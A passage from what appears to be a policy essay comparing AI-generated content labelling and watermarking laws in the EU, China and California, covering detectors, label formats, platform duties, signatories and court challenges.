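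Scott Aaronson, who worked on text watermarking at OpenAI, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public lacks effective detectors (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). Some of these gaps may be lawful under the exception for text, but that exception wouldn't excuse a company that has no detector for its pictures.

Separate detectors are also inconvenient, because someone with a suspicious picture doesn't know which company's tool made it and may have to try a dozen. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They can use a common system that sends each query to the right detectors, add a public marker to the file showing which detector to use, build a shared detector, or use another equally effective solution.

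### The visible label

The second part of the code covers deployers' visible labels. The label's main element is the letters "AI", and the EU provides a free icon. Viewers must be able to see the label without clicking. A video must show the label at the start, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that people who join late or see only a clip don't miss it. Audio must include a short spoken notice, or a recognisable sound if the company explains the sound to listeners.

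The drafters encourage companies to state whether AI generated the content or only modified it, but don't require this. A photograph with one altered face can therefore have the same label as a wholly invented scene. A single short label is easy to recognise, but it leaves out that AI only modified the photograph, which might be what a viewer most wants to know.

### Who signed?

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission's list. Of these, 103 signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic began marking Claude's output worldwide in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide as EU transparency rules take effect*).

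Amazon, Apple, TikTok, Midjourney, Adobe and xAI aren't on the list. That doesn't prove they refused, and they still have to obey the law. Adobe helped found C2PA, so its absence doesn't suggest that it opposes marking.

Whether a company has signed the code is also a poor guide to whether it marks its files. Three of the ten tools in the September audit come from signatories, yet six of the other seven added a machine-readable mark. The code requires both digitally signed metadata and a watermark, but the auditors found only an unsigned tag on files from Meta, which is a signatory. Meta still had more than two months to bring its existing tools into compliance, and its files may have carried a watermark that the auditors couldn't read.

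### China makes platforms look

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, also give duties to the platforms and users that handle content after an AI tool has produced it. AI services must put a hidden tag in a file's metadata, and many must also add a visible label. A compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format of both. On a picture, for example, the label's characters must be at least 5% of the shortest side in height, or 50 pixels if that side is 1,000 pixels.

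With words in place of the codes, the hidden tag looks like this:

```
{"AIGC": {
  "Label": "1",
  "ContentProducer": "code for the AI service",
  "ProduceID": "number of this file",
  "ReservedCode1": "security data",
  "ContentPropagator": "code for the platform",
  "PropagateID": "number of this post",
  "ReservedCode2": "security data"
}}
```

The AI service fills in the first half and the platform the second. The value of `Label` records how sure they are that AI made the content. A platform has to check each file for the tag and then show the public one of three notices:

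| What the platform finds | `Label` | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|---|
| A tag from an AI service | 1 | AI generated this |
| No tag, but the user says AI made it | 2 | AI may have generated this |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | 3 | The platform suspects that AI generated this |

Of the three laws, only China's sets rules for how platforms handle unmarked content. It also requires users to declare AI content when they post it and, unlike the EU's, does not exempt private individuals. It bans maliciously removing, forging or hiding labels. App stores must ask whether an app generates AI content and check its labelling before listing it, which makes them gatekeepers like the shops that demanded game ratings.

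A user may ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label. The service must first explain that the user is now responsible for labelling it, and then keep a record of the request for at least six months. The file number in the hidden tag could also help the authorities trace a file to its creator. Under the EU's guidelines, by contrast, companies should not process information about a file's creator in order to mark it.

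The Chinese tag has room for security data, but the standard doesn't require a signature like C2PA's, so anyone who ignores the law can add a false tag or delete a real one. For the third notice, platforms have to rely on software to spot traces of AI, so the notice will also appear on some genuine videos.

Large platforms, including WeChat and Douyin, introduced labelling functions when the measures took effect, and China's internet regulator has since reported punishing apps and accounts for missing labels. Those reports show that the regulator enforces the rules, but not what share of AI content has a label. Researchers could estimate that share better by uploading their own test files, as they have done on Western platforms.

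### California adds platforms later

California's AI Transparency Act covers tools that generate images, video or audio, but not text, and have more than a million monthly users. The state passed it in 2024, and an amendment in October 2025 moved its start date to 2 August 2026, the same day Article 50 of the EU AI Act takes effect.

A company must put a hidden disclosure in each file that gives the company's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique number. It must also offer a free public detector and give users the option of a visible label. If it licenses its model to another business, the contract must require that business to keep the marking function. If the company learns that a licensee has removed the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

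The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A single violation lasting 30 days would cost $150,000, which is trivial for a large AI company, although a court might count several violations at once.

The amendment gives more businesses a duty in stages:

| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users | Detect provenance data in widely used formats, show users that it exists, let them inspect it, and not knowingly strip it |
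| 1 January 2027 | Websites that host AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the required marks |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Let users mark genuine recordings on new devices |

The last duty is meant to help people verify real photographs. If enough of these had a signed record of the camera that took them, a journalist could look for proof that a picture is genuine instead of relying on a forger to leave an AI mark in place. Most cameras in use will not be able to create such a record for years, and people may still turn the function off.

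Early evidence suggests poor compliance with the detector requirement. In August 2026, just after California's duty began, Indicator couldn't find a detector from more than half of the companies it checked. Some of those companies may fall outside the Act, but most of them probably have enough users to be covered. There is no evidence yet on the platforms, which have until January to comply.

### A parody in court

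California has already lost a case over a different kind of AI label. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that used an AI imitation of her voice to mock her. That September the state passed two laws on election deepfakes. The first let people sue over deceptive election content and required a label on parodies, while the second required large platforms to remove or label such content. Kohls sued over the first law, and X and other platforms later joined the challenge to the second.

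In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal district judge blocked most of the first law in October 2024. The law required the label on a parody video to be as large as the largest text in the video. On Kohls's video, the label would have filled the screen and obscured the joke. The judge temporarily left in place the requirement for a spoken disclosure on audio recordings. In August 2025, the judge struck down the first law under the First Amendment and the second under Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

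Some AI labelling requirements may still be constitutional despite these rulings. The rulings come from a single district court and concern political speech, which American law protects most strongly, and the first law did much more than require labels. Under the *Zauderer* test for factual disclosures in commerce, a requirement to embed a hidden record of which program made a file and when should be much easier to defend than a requirement to label a video as deceptive.

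The AI Transparency Act also avoids the screen-filling label by letting users decide whether to show a label at all. This probably makes the law easier to defend in court but less useful to viewers, since someone who wants to deceive them will leave the label off. The EU's lighter rule for satire would address the judge's objection to the label's size while still requiring some disclosure.

It is harder to predict whether courts would uphold California's duties for platforms. A platform could argue that Section 230 protects it here too. The state could reply that the Act only requires the platform to show data already in the file, and doesn't punish it for hosting a post. If the state lost, California could end up requiring AI companies to add marks while leaving platforms free to ignore them, roughly as the EU does now.

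### Old faults, fixed and repeated

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who labels? | AI companies mark files, and professional users label deepfakes and some text | AI services add hidden tags and often visible labels, and users declare AI content | AI companies mark files, and users choose whether to show a label |
| Who must read and preserve the mark? | Platforms are only encouraged to | Platforms must read it, and nobody may maliciously remove it | Large platforms, from 2027 |
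| Who checks it? | National authorities and the AI Office, while companies test their own marks | Platforms, app stores and regulators | The state's attorney general and local government lawyers, who can sue |
| How is unmarked content treated? | No special rule | Platforms look for a user's declaration or traces of AI | No special rule |
| Who sets the format? | Industry, within the goals of the law and code | The government | Industry standards bodies |

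All three laws avoid the fault that ruined ICRA, which depended on millions of website owners to label their own sites. A few AI companies can now mark billions of files automatically, and the person who makes a picture doesn't have to do anything. Regulators also know who most of these companies are, whereas they didn't know who most senders of pornographic spam were.

China's law also addresses the weakness of the V-chip, which did nothing until a parent turned it on, by requiring platforms to show their notices to everyone. California will require something similar for marks in common formats, though platforms will have some freedom over how to display the information. The EU has no equivalent, which is the most serious gap in its law. Companies must now mark their output with both metadata and a watermark, but a platform can strip the metadata and never check for the watermark.

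Signed metadata is a clear improvement on Internet Explorer's privacy codes, where a site could send any string of letters. The EU's code of practice requires signatures, and California will require platforms to preserve them. China relies instead on its ban on forgery, which works only against people the authorities can find.

None of the laws deals well with people who run an AI model on their own computer. These users can remove the marking function, and under the EU's code, publishers of open models are only expected to warn against tampering with marks. The guidelines apply the full duties to complete open-source systems, but not to a bare model that somebody else builds into one. California's rule for download sites should make unmarked tools harder to find from 2027, but it doesn't affect copies that people already have. In 2005 the FTC rejected a general label for email because fraudsters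 would leave it off. The same objection applies to AI labels, though less strongly, because many deceivers use popular tools that add a mark whether or not the user wants one.

### Does any law require a rating of harm?

None of these three laws requires a safety label. According to the Commission's guidelines, Article 50 concerns how content was made, and a label should not affect whether the content is illegal. Labelling a picture of child abuse, for example, does not make it lawful.

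Since 2 December, the EU's AI Act has banned systems meant to produce some of the worst material: realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out that the ban also covers a general tool if such images are a foreseeable result and the company has no adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the fine for a missing mark. Regulators enforcing the ban will have to judge how well a system's safeguards work, much as AILuminate's testers do, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish a grade.

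The AI Act sorts systems into risk categories, mainly by their use. A system that ranks job applicants falls into a stricter category than an ordinary chatbot, however well either behaves. Two chatbots with the same purpose can have the same legal duties even if one gives dangerous medical advice ten times as often. Germany's planned age ratings for apps, which will also cover chatbots, come closer to rating harm. But each rating describes the app as a whole and can't warn a child about a particular answer.
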